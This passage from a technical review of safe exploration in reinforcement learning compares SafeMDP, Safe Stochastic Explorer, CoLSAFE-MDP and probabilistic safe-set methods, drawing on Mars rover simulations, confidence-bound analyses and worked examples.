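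The agent no longer needs τ, because each support consists of one known state. It can check on a map whether a set is closed and whether a path leads home. But to judge states it has not visited, it must assume that the safety value changes gradually from one state to the next. This assumption suits slopes and temperatures better than abrupt hazards. Wachi, Kajino and Munawar (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety*, extend SafeMDP to hazards that change over time, but explicitly leave out cliffs and rocks, which are either present or absent. The method would also miss an open lift shaft at the end of a corridor, because measurements in the corridor would give no sign of it.

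### Predicting safety values with a Gaussian process

SafeMDP predicts safety values with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of states are jointly normal. A function k(s, s′), the kernel, sets how strongly the values at two states vary together, and usually falls with distance. Before any measurement, the predicted mean is 0 everywhere. After one measurement y at state s₁, with noise variance v, the mean and variance at any other state s are

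μ(s) = k(s, s₁)·y / (k(s₁, s₁) + v),

σ²(s) = k(s, s) − k(s, s₁)² / (k(s₁, s₁) + v).

With more measurements, matrices replace these numbers. In Turchetta and colleagues' Mars experiment, the ground height has a standard deviation of 10 m before any measurement. One measurement reduces this to about 0.9 m for ground 1 m away, but only to about 8.5 m for ground 14.5 m away.

The agent turns these predictions into confidence intervals μ(s) ± √β_t·σ(s), where β_t is the confidence factor. At each iteration, it intersects the new interval with all the earlier ones. The lower bound l_t(s) therefore never decreases, and a certified state stays certified.

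The agent also knows a Lipschitz constant L for the safety value. If a state s′ in its safe set has the lower bound l_t(s′), then a state s at distance d is safe whenever

l_t(s′) − L·d ≥ h,

because r(s) is at least r(s′) − L·d, and r(s′) is at least l_t(s′). With L = 0.2 per metre, for example, a lower bound 0.6 above the threshold certifies everything within three metres.

### Reaching a state and getting back

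SafeMDP maintains two sets of states. The larger one, S_t, contains every state that passes the Lipschitz test. The smaller one, Ŝ_t, is the estimated safe set. A state in S_t enters Ŝ_t if it meets two further conditions:

- Reach: a single action leads to it from the previous estimated safe set, Ŝ_{t−1}.
- Return: a path of any length through S_t leads from it back to Ŝ_{t−1}.

The return condition serves the same purpose as ASE's return loop. SafeMDP has no closure loop because its actions always lead to the intended state, so a single safe path back is enough.

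These are sets of states, whereas ASE's are sets of state-action pairs. When safety depends on the action, as it does on a slope, Turchetta and colleagues add a state for each action. The agent passes through the added state on its way to the next one, and the added state has the safety value of the action.

The agent chooses its next measurement among the expanders, which are states in Ŝ_t where a result at the top of the confidence interval would certify a new state. It takes the shortest safe path to the most uncertain expander, measures there and updates both sets. It stops when no expanders remain or when none of their intervals is wider than a chosen accuracy ε.

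### Is the estimated safe set connected?

Turchetta and colleagues prove that if the initial safe set is connected, the agent can travel between any two states in Ŝ_t without leaving S_t. The route is safe, but it may pass through states outside Ŝ_t.

Suppose three rooms form a one-way loop, in which A leads only to B, B only to C, and C only back to A. The agent starts with A and then learns that all three rooms are safe. B joins the estimated safe set Ŝ_t because the agent can reach it in one step and return through C. C is not added yet because it is two steps from A. Ŝ_t is now {A, B}, which is not a communicating set because the only way out of B leads outside it. The agent is in no danger, but it must plan its routes through S_t, which includes C, as the pseudocode specifies. In the accompanying text, the agent searches only Ŝ_t, where it would find no way back from B.

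The gap is temporary. The first state on any return path is certified, lies one step from the estimated safe set and has its own return path, so SafeMDP adds it in the next iteration. Once the set stops growing, it therefore contains all its return paths and is communicating in the strict sense.

### What the estimate ends up containing

The main theorem limits the estimated safe set from both sides. Let R̄_ε be the set of states that the agent could add, starting from the initial safe set, if it knew the safety value of every certified state to within ε. R̄_0 is the same set for an agent that knows these values exactly. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state, and after finitely many measurements

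R̄_ε ⊆ Ŝ_t ⊆ R̄_0.

The right-hand inclusion is containment. The left-hand one is completeness, which ASE has only relative to its width test.

A corridor of six cells shows how the two limits differ. The robot starts in cell 1 and can move both ways. The threshold is 0, and the safety value can change by at most 1 between adjacent cells.

| Cell | Safety value | In R̄_ε for ε = 0.3 | In R̄_0 |
|---|---|---|---|
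| 1 | 2.9 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 2.4 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 1.7 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 1.2 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0.8 | no | yes |
| 6 | 0.5 | no | no |

A robot that knows the value of cell 4 exactly can certify cell 5, because 1.2 − 1 is above the threshold. If it knows the value only to within 0.3, it can count on only 0.9, which is too low to certify cell 5. The theorem guarantees that the robot will certify the first four cells and allows it to certify the fifth.

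The sixth cell is also safe, but the robot never certifies it, even with exact measurements, because the value of 0.8 in cell 5 is too low to rule out danger in the next cell. R̄_0 is therefore smaller than the set of all safe states that the robot could visit and return from. It leaves out those that the robot could reach only through barely safe states.

The theorem also limits the number of measurements, t*. It is the smallest integer for which

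t* / (β_{t*}·γ_{t*}) ≥ C·|R̄_0| / ε²,

where C depends on the noise and γ_t is the most information that t measurements can give about the safety values (not the discount factor). Halving ε therefore at least quadruples the number of measurements. Rapidly changing safety values also require more of them, because γ_t is then larger.

### The Mars experiment

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a terrain model of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, divided into one-metre cells, compared with 20-metre cells in Moldovan and Abbeel's earlier study. The simulated rover could move to any of the four neighbouring cells. A real rover may be damaged trying to climb a slope steeper than 30°. The safety value of a move was the height of the current cell minus the height of the next. The safety threshold corresponded to a climb of 25°, or about 47 cm per metre, which is about 11 cm less than the climb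 at 30°.

Driving downhill always counted as safe, so the rover could enter a crater in one corner but not leave it. The area also contained a hill too steep to climb. The researchers ran each version of the algorithm for 525 iterations or until its first unsafe action.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe action |
| No return condition | Soon got stuck in a state with no safe path to its next target |
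| No safety condition | Crossed the edge of the crater and later attempted an unsafe move |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |
| Both conditions, but no preference for expanders | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |

Neither condition worked without the other here. The version without the return condition never tried to climb a steep slope and still failed. The version without the safety condition checked that it could get back, but it used a map that showed every move as possible, so the check ruled out nothing.

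The algorithm in the experiment differed slightly from the one in the theorem. It used the Gaussian process intervals directly to certify moves and applied the Lipschitz constant only to find expanders. It also used a much smaller confidence factor than the theorem's. The researchers had to tune the model's parameters to get both safety and satisfactory exploration, which a rover on unknown ground could not do by trial and error.

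### The confidence factor in theory and in practice

The theorem requires

β_t = 2B + 300·γ_t·log³(t/δ),

where B is a bound on the squared norm of the safety function in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a space of functions that the kernel defines. Roughly, the norm measures how rough a function is by the standards of the kernel.

This formula gives intervals too wide for any rover to certify anything new. With the Mars experiment's height model and noise level, and δ = 0.05, the second term alone makes √β_t about 199 at the first measurement and more than 1,000 by the 525th. Since the standard deviation of an unmeasured height is 10 m, the first interval would extend about 2 km in each direction.

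Turchetta and colleagues therefore set β_t to 2 throughout, which they explain is meant to give safety in each iteration, not over the whole run. This puts the lower bound 1.41 standard deviations below the mean. Even if the model is exactly right, any single bound has about an 8% chance of being too high. The risk of an accident is lower, because most moves are not close to the threshold, but neither the theorem nor the choice of 2 determines how much lower.

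Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that shortcuts of this kind can fail badly. They studied SafeOpt, the algorithm that Turchetta and colleagues adapted for a moving agent. SafeOpt looks for the best input to an unknown function, such as the best settings for a machine, without ever trying an input whose value is below a threshold. Using a heuristic confidence factor invalidates its theoretical guarantee, but as far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants has used one, including SafeMDP's.

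In their first test, they generated 100 random functions and 10,000 sets of noisy measurements for each. Intervals of two standard deviations, wider than SafeMDP's published formula gives, missed part of the function in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 sets. The number varied widely across functions, with a standard deviation of 3,882. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a single function with a valid Lipschitz constant, and 2,862 runs tried at least one unsafe input. The exact rate would differ for another function or for a rover. But a designer who fixes the factor in advance cannot know which kind of function the agent will meet, and tuning it during operation would require the agent to have accidents.

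### Replacing the shortcut

Part of the problem is the crude formula for β_t. Fiedler and colleagues replace it with a newer bound that the agent can compute from its own data and that is often not much wider than the usual heuristics. Their version of SafeOpt, Real-β-SafeOpt, keeps the original guarantee but still requires an upper bound on the RKHS norm. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, engineers cannot currently derive such a bound from what they usually know about a system, and a wrong bound leads to significant safety violations. SafeMDP has the same weakness because its theorem requires B.

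Fiedler and colleagues' second algorithm, LoSBO, does without the norm. It assumes a known Lipschitz constant L and measurement errors no larger than a known E. If the agent measures y at one input, every input at distance d is safe when

y − E − L·d ≥ h.

The Gaussian process then only helps decide what to try next, so a badly chosen confidence factor can waste time but cannot cause an accident.

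Others have tried to estimate the norm from data. *PACSBO* (2024) proposed an algorithm for this, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives a method with a safety theorem. The 2025 method generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far, calculates the norm of each, and chooses a bound near the top of the range. With 130 random functions, one can be 99% confident that the bound holds with probability at least 95%.

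The theorem assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random ones. That is hard to justify for a particular piece of ground. If the terrain is smooth around the landing site and rough further out, the random functions will reflect the smooth part and whatever the designer assumed about the rest. The Lipschitz constant is easier to defend because it has a physical meaning that a geologist or an engineer can judge, but like the norm, it has to come from outside knowledge.

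### When movement is random but its probabilities are known

SafeMDP assumes that each move succeeds, but a rover may skid on sand. Safe Stochastic Explorer, an algorithm by Shinde and colleagues, allows for random movement if the agent knows the probability of every outcome. It also assumes a Lipschitz constant, a Gaussian process model of the unknown safety values, and an initial safe set in which some action always keeps the agent safe.

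Checking that the agent can return is harder here because one action can have several outcomes. Let S be the current safe set and I the set of states that appear safe on their own. The return operator first keeps each state in I that has an action with a positive probability of reaching S and no chance of leaving I. It repeats this step to find longer return paths. It then replaces I with the states it has kept and starts again, until nothing changes.

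Suppose the robot knows all the transition probabilities in its five-state building and has correctly concluded that only X is dangerous in itself. S is {D, C} and I is {D, C, R, B}. The ramp, R, passes because going back leads to the corridor with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot on the ramp. The basement, B, fails because climbing may lead to X and staying keeps the robot in the basement.

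A state may pass only because the set still contains another state that is later removed, so the operator has to start again after removing states. ASE repeats its loops for the same reason.

The arrival operator then adds a state only if some action from the safe set can lead to it and every other possible outcome of that action also has a safe return. In the original building, C up passes this test. The result is {D, C, R}, the states of the true safe set.

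Shinde and colleagues define a safe return as a fixed sequence of actions that brings the agent back with probability 1, but their computation chooses an action for each state. A robot needs this more permissive version, because the right action after a skid may depend on where the robot ends up. They show that the operators finish in finitely many steps, but do not prove a two-sided result like SafeMDP's. They also use a fixed confidence factor in practice, and cite earlier work, including the SafeMDP paper, to show that this is enough. Fiedler and colleagues' experiments make that hard to defend as a general claim.

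In simulation, they compared their method with a goal-directed successor to SafeMDP that treats movement as deterministic. They modified the successor to check its intended next state before each move.

| Task | Method | Reached the goal | Violated safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 80 trials | Deterministic baseline | 35% | 65% |
| Grid, 80 trials | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% |
| Continuous space, 425 runs | Deterministic baseline | 42% | 50% |
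| Continuous space, 425 runs | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70% | 7% |
| Continuous space, 425 runs | Safe Stochastic Explorer, relaxed | 88% | 10% |

The grid was a severe test because each move went in the intended direction with a probability of only 0.35 and otherwise ended on one of the two neighbouring diagonals. Even so, 80 trials without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 3.7%, at 95% confidence.

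In the continuous version, the noise could push the robot almost two step lengths off course. Tracking exact sets of states is impractical in a continuous space, so Shinde and colleagues drop the return condition there. The agent still checks that it will probably arrive safely, but it may get stuck. About 23% of runs with the standard version neither reached the goal nor violated safety. The relaxed version lowers the confidence factor by 1% whenever the agent finds no new target, down to a minimum of 1.45. This gets most of those runs unstuck but leads to more violations. The researchers attribute the violations mainly to poorly chosen Gaussian process parameters, which a designer would also have to choose without knowing the terrain.

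They also used the method for a robot arm that has to push past containers of unknown weight without tipping them over. The movement probabilities were not known either, so the researchers assumed a level of randomness. When they assumed a variance of 0.000175, the arm reached its goal in 82% of 55 trials and violated safety in 4%. With 0.0002, it had no violations but reached the goal in only 76%. The deterministic baseline reached the goal in 36% and violated safety in 51%.

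### Cheaper predictions

The time needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so going from 50 measurements to 300 makes an update take about 216 times as long. Murali and colleagues' algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, avoids this by predicting each safety value as a weighted average of the measurements within a distance λ. The agent stores a few running sums for each state and updates only the sums for states near the latest measurement, so the time per update stays constant. Movement is again deterministic and known.

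If all N measurements within distance λ of a state have equal weight, the prediction for that state is off by at most

Lλ + σ·(√(1+N)/N)·√(2 ln(2|S|·√(1+N)/δ)),

where σ is the noise level and |S| the number of states. The first term allows for the difference between the state and its neighbours, and the second for noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for all states at all times. The bound requires a known Lipschitz constant but no RKHS norm, so it avoids the assumption that Fiedler and colleagues found hardest to justify. Unlike LoSBO, it doesn't require a hard limit on measurement errors either.

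The agent first explores until every certified state's interval is at most 2β̄ wide, where β̄ is a chosen accuracy, and then maximises its reward. Murali and colleagues prove that exploration takes at most D·|S|·N_β̄ moves. D is the length of the longest shortest path between certified states, and N_β̄ nearby measurements are enough to bring the error below β̄.

In Murali and colleagues' 20 by 20 test grid, L is 0.08, λ is 1 and σ is 0.04. For δ = 0.05 and β̄ = 0.1, the formula requires 97 measurements. If the furthest cells are 38 moves apart, exploration takes at most about 1.5 million moves. They note that the agent usually needs far fewer, because each measurement also gives information about neighbouring states.

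The final policy's value is within 2β̄/(1 − γ) of the best, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, this bound is 20 out of a possible 100. More data cannot reduce the bound below 16 unless the designer also reduces λ, because the term Lλ does not shrink with more data. The algorithm maximises reward only over certified states, so the comparison is sound only if the best safe policy stays within them. Murali and colleagues do not prove that the agent certifies everything such a policy needs.

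Like CoLSAFE-MDP, the 2020 algorithm SNO-MDP explores first and then maximises reward, but it uses Gaussian processes. On a 40 by 40 grid of Martian terrain, exploration took CoLSAFE-MDP 0.79 seconds of computing time, compared with 10.73 seconds for SNO-MDP. CoLSAFE-MDP had no safety violations, while SNO-MDP had one. CoLSAFE-MDP also had a higher mean reward, at 0.98 against 0.57.

The speed advantage is convincing and follows from the design, but the other results are less convincing. Murali and colleagues report that CoLSAFE-MDP certified 1,979 safe states, nearly three times SNO-MDP's 674, but the grid has only 1,600 cells, a sixth of them unsafe, so 1,979 cannot be a count of different safe cells. The version of SNO-MDP in the comparison also stops expanding its safe set early, once the best policy no longer leads outwards, so it would certify fewer states anyway. Setting L = 0.08 per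 cell assumes that flat ground takes at least seven cells to steepen to the 29° safety limit, and they do not report whether the real terrain changes that slowly.

Neither grid experiment tests the return condition, because safety depends only on the cell and the robot can undo every move. It can always step back to the certified cell it came from. Testing whether the agent avoids traps would require one-way moves, like driving into the crater in SafeMDP's experiment.

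### Hazards that change over time

All these algorithms rely on safe states staying safe. For a solar-powered rover near the Moon's south pole, a cell that is sunlit now may be dark tomorrow, so the true safe set can shrink. Wachi and colleagues handle this by including time in the Gaussian process and using a second Lipschitz constant to limit how fast safety values can change. In their lunar simulation, the limit is 0.01 per step, and each step lasts about 1.8 hours. Using that limit alone, a cell whose lower bound is 0.25 above the safety threshold can be certified safe for 25 steps, or about 45 hours.

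The return condition also has to change, because the state the agent came from may no longer be safe. The agent needs a move into the next step's safe set, but that set depends on the one after it. Wachi and colleagues avoid this chain of dependence by using a cautious substitute, the set of states they can already certify as safe for the next step from current data.

In the lunar simulation, the algorithm took no unsafe actions in 200 steps, while a version that ignored changes over time took 17. On 100 randomly generated grids, the algorithm had no failures, while the other version had 36. The algorithm was very cautious, identifying only 24% of the safe states in the lunar simulation and 43% on the grids. Both simulations used the fixed confidence factor of 2.

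The new return condition is weaker than SafeMDP's. It guarantees the agent a safe place for the next step, but not a way to leave before that place also becomes unsafe. For example, a rover could follow a shrinking patch of sunlight from one certified cell to the next until the patch disappeared. Wachi and colleagues therefore say only that their method makes getting stuck less likely.

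## When a small probability of failure is allowed

The safety guarantees of ASE and SafeMDP allow for failure only because the confidence bounds may be wrong. But an agent with a correct model can also fail, because the environment is random. More data makes wrong bounds less likely but does not reduce the risk of R rush.

Designers often have to accept some risk of failure. Moldovan and Abbeel argue that in most environments an unlucky sequence of events has a tiny chance of breaking the system, so requiring a guarantee that the system can return is too restrictive. A designer who allows a nonzero probability of failure must decide whether the limit applies to each step, each run or the machine's lifetime.

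### Limits per step and limits per run

Limiting the risk at each step gives little protection over many steps. With a risk of 0.1% per step, an agent has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. Roderick and colleagues warn that an agent that is only safe with high probability at every step will eventually take a dangerous action. Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2024) prove a version of this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time*. If each step causes damage with probability b, given that none has happened yet, the chance of damage at some point is the sum of (1 − b)ᵗ⁻¹·b over all steps t, which is 1.

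They state the result for any policy that meets a limit on the risk at each step, but their proof only works if the risk stays at b. If an agent's risk at step t is 1% divided by t², the risk never exceeds 1% at any step, and the total over all steps is less than 1.7%. A per-step limit therefore allows damage without making it certain.

Mazumdar and colleagues instead limit the risk of a whole run, which ends when the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state. A state is p-safe under a given policy if the probability of reaching an unsafe state before a goal is at most p. For a run that starts in a given state, this condition is

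Σ n(s, a)·κ(s, a) ≤ p, summed over all state-action pairs,

where n(s, a) is the average number of times the policy uses the pair in a run, and κ(s, a) is the probability that one use leads directly to an unsafe state.

Suppose the only hazardous pair the robot uses is R rush, with κ = 0.05. If p = 0.1, the condition allows at most two rushes per run.

| Planned rushes | Chance of survival | Average number of rushes | Average number × 0.05 |
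|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.9025 | 1.95 | 0.0975 |
| 3 | 0.857 | 2.85 | 0.143 |

The averages are below the planned numbers because damage ends some runs early. A fixed safe set could allow either unlimited rushes or none, so the limit has to apply to the policy as a whole.

The best policy may have to be random. After two rushes, the robot has a little of its allowed risk left, which it can use up by rushing a third time with probability 5.5%.

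A limit on the probability of failure per run still lets risk build up over many runs. If each of ten runs has a 10% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 65%. That may be acceptable for a cheap, replaceable drone, but not for a single rover on Mars.

### A required chance of getting home

Moldovan and Abbeel define safety for policies from the start. Their agent does not know the transition function, but has a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible transition functions. The agent leaves its home state s₀ under an outbound policy. At a random recall time N, it switches to a return policy. The outbound policy is safe at level q if some return policy satisfies

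E[P(the agent reaches s₀ from S_N)] ≥ q,

where S_N is the agent's state at the recall. The average is over the belief, the random outcomes of the agent's actions and the recall time. In their example, the operator of a helicopter may call it back at any moment, perhaps because fuel is running low, and it should then land safely with probability q.

This definition counts a robot that cannot leave the basement as just as much a failure as one that has been wrecked. It also combines two sources of failure, chance and uncertainty about the transitions. A return probability of 0.98 can mean that the robot knows the way home but has a 2% chance of an accident along it, or that it is 98% sure of a route that either always works or never does.

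Moldovan and Abbeel give counter-examples to three simpler definitions. One defines safety by a set of states or state-action pairs. In their example, action a in the home state leads to a trap with probability 0.2 and otherwise to a state B. At B, the agent can use harmless actions or an action c, which leads to the trap with probability 0.1. A policy that takes action a once and then only harmless actions is safe at level 0.8, while one that keeps choosing c eventually ends in the trap with probability 1. Both policies use action a and visit B, so neither a nor B can be labelled safe or unsafe. Forbidding c would rule out the second policy, but the agent could still go home and take action a again, which reduces its chance of avoiding the trap to 0.64.

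Another definition would require only that a way home exists, whatever the true transition function is. Suppose the basement has two exits, one to the corridor and one to a locked room, and the robot considers both arrangements equally likely. It has to choose an exit without knowing which is right, so it gets home with a probability of only one half. Going down would still count as perfectly safe under this definition, because a way home exists in either case.

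The remaining definition would use the average of all the transition functions the agent considers possible. Suppose the robot thinks it can either always climb a basement staircase or never climb it, with equal probability, and that a failed attempt does no harm. In the average model, each attempt succeeds half the time, so a robot that keeps trying is certain to get home. In reality, if the first attempt fails, all the others will too, so the chance of getting home is one half.

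This last mistake is easy to make because planning with a single average model is convenient. A rover facing a slope of unknown steepness has the same problem as the robot on the staircase, because the steepness is the same on every attempt. In Moldovan and Abbeel's Mars simulation, requiring a 98% chance of return under the average model worked as badly as having no safety requirement.

### Why checking the definition is hard

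Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a policy exists that is safe at a given level is NP-hard, so it can be computationally intractable. They show that a fast method for this problem would also solve 3SAT, which is the problem of deciding whether true and false values can be chosen so that every clause in a list has at least one of its three conditions met.

In their construction, the way home passes through a group of three states for each clause. Each state stands for one of the clause's options, and the agent can leave it only if that option is true. The agent considers all combinations of true and false values equally likely. A route home has no chance of working if it relies on two contradictory options, such as U and not-U. The agent therefore has a chance of getting home only if a single choice of values satisfies every clause.

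The construction works because the same unknown fact can affect several states. If the states were unrelated, no two steps of a route could contradict each other. But a safe explorer needs such connections to learn about a state-action pair before trying it, as ASE does with analogies. By contrast, finding the true safe set is fast when the agent knows the supports, because there is then only one set of possible transitions to consider.

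### A lower bound the agent can compute

Moldovan and Abbeel avoid the intractable problem by calculating a lower bound on the chance of return. A policy that meets the requirement under this bound also meets it in fact, although the agent may reject some policies that are safe. The bound uses the average model T̄ but adds a penalty for each state-action pair:

σ(s, a) = Σ E[min(0, T(s, a, s′) − T̄(s, a, s′))], summed over all states s′,

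where the average is over the agent's belief about T. The penalty is zero if the agent knows the transition probabilities exactly, even if the outcome is random, and negative otherwise. It therefore charges the agent only for what it does not know. Known hazards, like the 5% risk of R rush, enter the calculation through the average model.

For a move that either always works or never does, the penalty is −2p(1 − p), where p is the agent's belief that it works. Let v be the bound on the robot's chance of getting up the doubtful staircase. In the average model, the first climb succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves the robot where it was, so

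v = −2p(1 − p) + p + (1 − p)v,

which gives v = 2p − 1. With p = 0.5, the bound is 0, the true chance is 0.5, and the average model without a penalty gives 1.

In this example, the bound overstates the chance of failure by a factor of two. Moldovan and Abbeel report the same factor from their grid experiments. In one of them, moving east leaves a way back with probability 0.8, but their explorer makes this move only if the required level is at most 0.6, which equals 2 × 0.8 − 1. Half the penalty would have been enough there, but their theorem does not justify halving it in general.

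The agent first finds the return policy with the best lower bound from each state, then looks for the outbound policy with the most expected exploration that keeps the bound above q. These policies are often randomized, and in experiments some of them wandered inefficiently. The agent therefore takes whichever of the policy's possible actions has the best safety value, and replans after every step.

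### What the rover gained

For their Mars simulation, Moldovan and Abbeel divided the terrain into 5,000 cells. The rover could climb slopes of up to 5° and descend slopes of up to 45°. Its initial belief about the heights came from satellite data, and it could measure the ground around it, with larger errors further away. The table gives the reduction in the entropy of the rover's map after 15,000 steps.

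| Required chance of return | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

In a separate test, safe explorers also uncovered a larger share of randomly generated grids than ordinary explorers did. Moldovan and Abbeel ran between 20 and 1,000 trials for each grid size, from 10 by 10 to 40 by 40 cells. The Mars results are weaker evidence because they cover one area and include only one figure per safety level. They show what a rover can gain by accepting more risk, but not how often a rover with a 70% requirement gets stuck.

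The percentages in this simulation reflect only uncertainty about the terrain, because the rover's moves are deterministic once it knows the heights. In ASE, δ bounds the total risk of this kind over the whole run, whereas the rover can take a new risk on every doubtful slope.

The requirement also resets with each plan. In Moldovan and Abbeel's pseudocode, the rover's current position becomes its home every time it plans, so the rover only has to be able to return to where it was when it made the plan. A rover that accepted a 2% chance of getting stuck each time, 50 times over, would have a 64% chance of getting stuck at some point. To limit the risk over the whole mission, a designer would have to keep the original home or track the risk already taken.

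### Why sets work when the required probability is 1

Moldovan and Abbeel's argument against safe sets does not undermine ASE, because the pairs ASE certifies stay harmless however often the agent uses them. When the agent knows T, the required level is 1 and damage leaves no way home, the policies that are safe by Moldovan and Abbeel's definition are exactly those that stay within the true safe set. A policy that uses only returnable pairs meets the requirement, but one that might use any other pair fails, because the recall could come immediately afterwards, when the agent is no longer certain to get home. They also mention that their method could limit the probability of leaving a set of pairs known to be safe.

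Sets can also work at lower levels if the agent tracks its remaining risk. *ProSh* (2025) pairs each state with a risk budget, the average discounted cost the agent may still incur. The agent's choices must keep the average risk after a step approximately equal to the risk before it, and some policy must be able to stay approximately within the remaining budget.

Suppose the robot is on the ramp with a budget of 0.1, and ignore discounting. A rush uses up 0.05. The robot survives with probability 0.95, and its new budget b must then satisfy 0.05 + 0.95b = 0.1, so b is about 0.053. By the same calculation, a second rush leaves about 0.003, which is not enough for a third. Whether the robot may rush on the ramp therefore depends on its remaining budget, so it can again use a fixed list of permitted actions as long as each entry includes the budget.

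*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also restricts the agent's actions in an enlarged set of states that includes safety information. According to the paper, this guarantees safety during and after learning without excluding the best safe policy. It also makes the problem larger, because the agent needs a separate entry for each combination of state and safety budget.

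If safety has to last forever, however, some set without any risk must still exist. In *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets*, Gao, Johansson and Xie (2019) study sets in which a controller can keep a system with at least a chosen probability, either for N steps or forever. They show that any such set for unlimited time contains a robust controlled invariant set, in which the controller can keep the system whatever happens. In a finite environment, this is true because an agent always ends up in some end component. Any set in which it has a chance of staying forever must therefore contain an end component, and end components are closed.

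Suppose the basement is flooded and the robot must climb out at once to avoid damage. If the required probability is 0.9, the states D, C, R and B form a set of Gao and colleagues' kind for unlimited time. From the basement, the robot can climb to the corridor with probability 0.9 and then stay within the true safe set permanently. The basement therefore qualifies as a starting point, but the robot cannot visit it freely, because each trip down adds another 10% risk of damage.

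### Sets with a time limit

Gao and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities are known. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, a 2026 paper by Kazumune Hashimoto and colleagues, estimates (N, ε) sets from data. From any state in an (N, ε) set, some policy keeps the agent inside the set for N steps with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The number ε is the risk from the environment's randomness, and a separate number, η, is the confidence that the set estimated from the data is correct.

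Like Shi and colleagues' algorithm, the method uses a linear model. It treats the transition probabilities as a linear function of known features of each state-action pair. To test a candidate set Ω, the agent works backwards from the end of the period. The chance of being inside at step N is 1 for states in Ω and 0 for all others. At each earlier step, the chance for a state in Ω is the average chance at the next step under the best action. The agent estimates these averages by least squares and subtracts a margin of error. It keeps only the states whose final value is at least 1 − ε.

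Hashimoto and colleagues prove that, for a candidate set chosen in advance, all the states kept really pass the test with probability at least η. But removing states shrinks the set, which can make other states fail, so the agent has to repeat the test until it removes no more states. The guarantee doesn't automatically cover the final set, because the agent used the data to choose it. A search through many candidates can easily settle on one that looks safe only because of sampling errors.

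The method tests the finished set once, using a second, independent dataset. If the set passes, it is an (N, ε) set with confidence η. This proves containment for one set at a time. Each later update needs fresh data or a correction for repeated testing, and the chance of a mistake grows with the number of updates. Collecting the second dataset also requires fresh restarts, which are not available for a robot that nobody can reset.

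For each step, the method lists the actions that leave a high enough chance of staying inside the certified set, provided that the agent acts well afterwards. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that when N is greater than 1, choosing from these lists independently at each step may not preserve the guarantee.

R rush shows how this can go wrong. Let ε be 0.1, let Ω contain D, C and R, and suppose the robot knows all the probabilities. From C and R, the robot can stay in Ω with certainty by choosing back every time. If it rushes once and then chooses back every time, it therefore has a 95% chance of staying in Ω. This is above the 90% threshold, so R rush is on the list for every step. But a robot that starts on the ramp, rushes whenever it is there and goes up whenever it is in the corridor has only an 87.4% chance of staying in Ω for five steps, because it keeps taking new risks instead of choosing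 back after the first rush. To keep the guarantee, the robot has to follow a matching plan for all the remaining steps.

The problem does not arise with ASE, whose certified pairs are safe in any order.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested their method on a version of MountainCar, a simulation in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They compared two learning methods with and without a shield that blocked actions outside the approved lists.

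| Learning method | Runs without a violation | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| DQN with shield | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| SARSA | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| SARSA with shield | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The shield clearly helped, although 30 runs without a violation are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 9.5%, at 95% confidence. SARSA reached the goal less often with the shield, probably because the car has to build up speed near the edge of the safe region. The experiment provides little evidence about ε, because the car's movements contain no randomness.

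The paper does not address connectivity. An (N, ε) set only has to keep the agent inside, so the original basement, where the robot can stay forever without harm, qualifies by itself for any N, even with ε = 0. Two rooms with no route between them would also qualify as a single set.

### Learning a safe set by taking limited risks

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications*, Huh and Yang (2020) look for all states from which some policy keeps the risk of damage during a run at or below a tolerance α. Their agent learns without a model of the transitions. It starts with a policy that is already safe in some states and improves it step by step.

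The method controls risk with a Lyapunov function L, which gives each state an upper limit on its chance of damage. A policy is allowed only if L at every state is at least as high as the average value of L after the next step, with damage counted as 1. Applying this condition repeatedly shows that the policy's true risk never exceeds L. The agent chooses L to be at most α throughout the current safe set, then considers only policies that meet the condition. Every state that was safe under the old policy therefore remains safe under the new one.

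The agent uses its permitted risk to explore. In one example, five states lie in a row and the agent knows that the first three are safe. It has never visited the other two, so it assumes that they lead to damage. In the third state, it moves to the fourth with probability α and turns back otherwise. Even if the fourth state does lead to damage, the risk is no more than α. If the agent visits that state and returns safely, it can lower its estimate of the danger there and eventually add the state to its safe set.

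A robot with no practice ramp could use this method to learn about the real one, which it could never do with ASE, but it would risk damage. With α = 0.2 and a deadly ramp, it would have an 89% chance of at least one accident in ten runs. The method restarts the environment after each accident, which is reasonable in a simulation but not for a single expensive machine.

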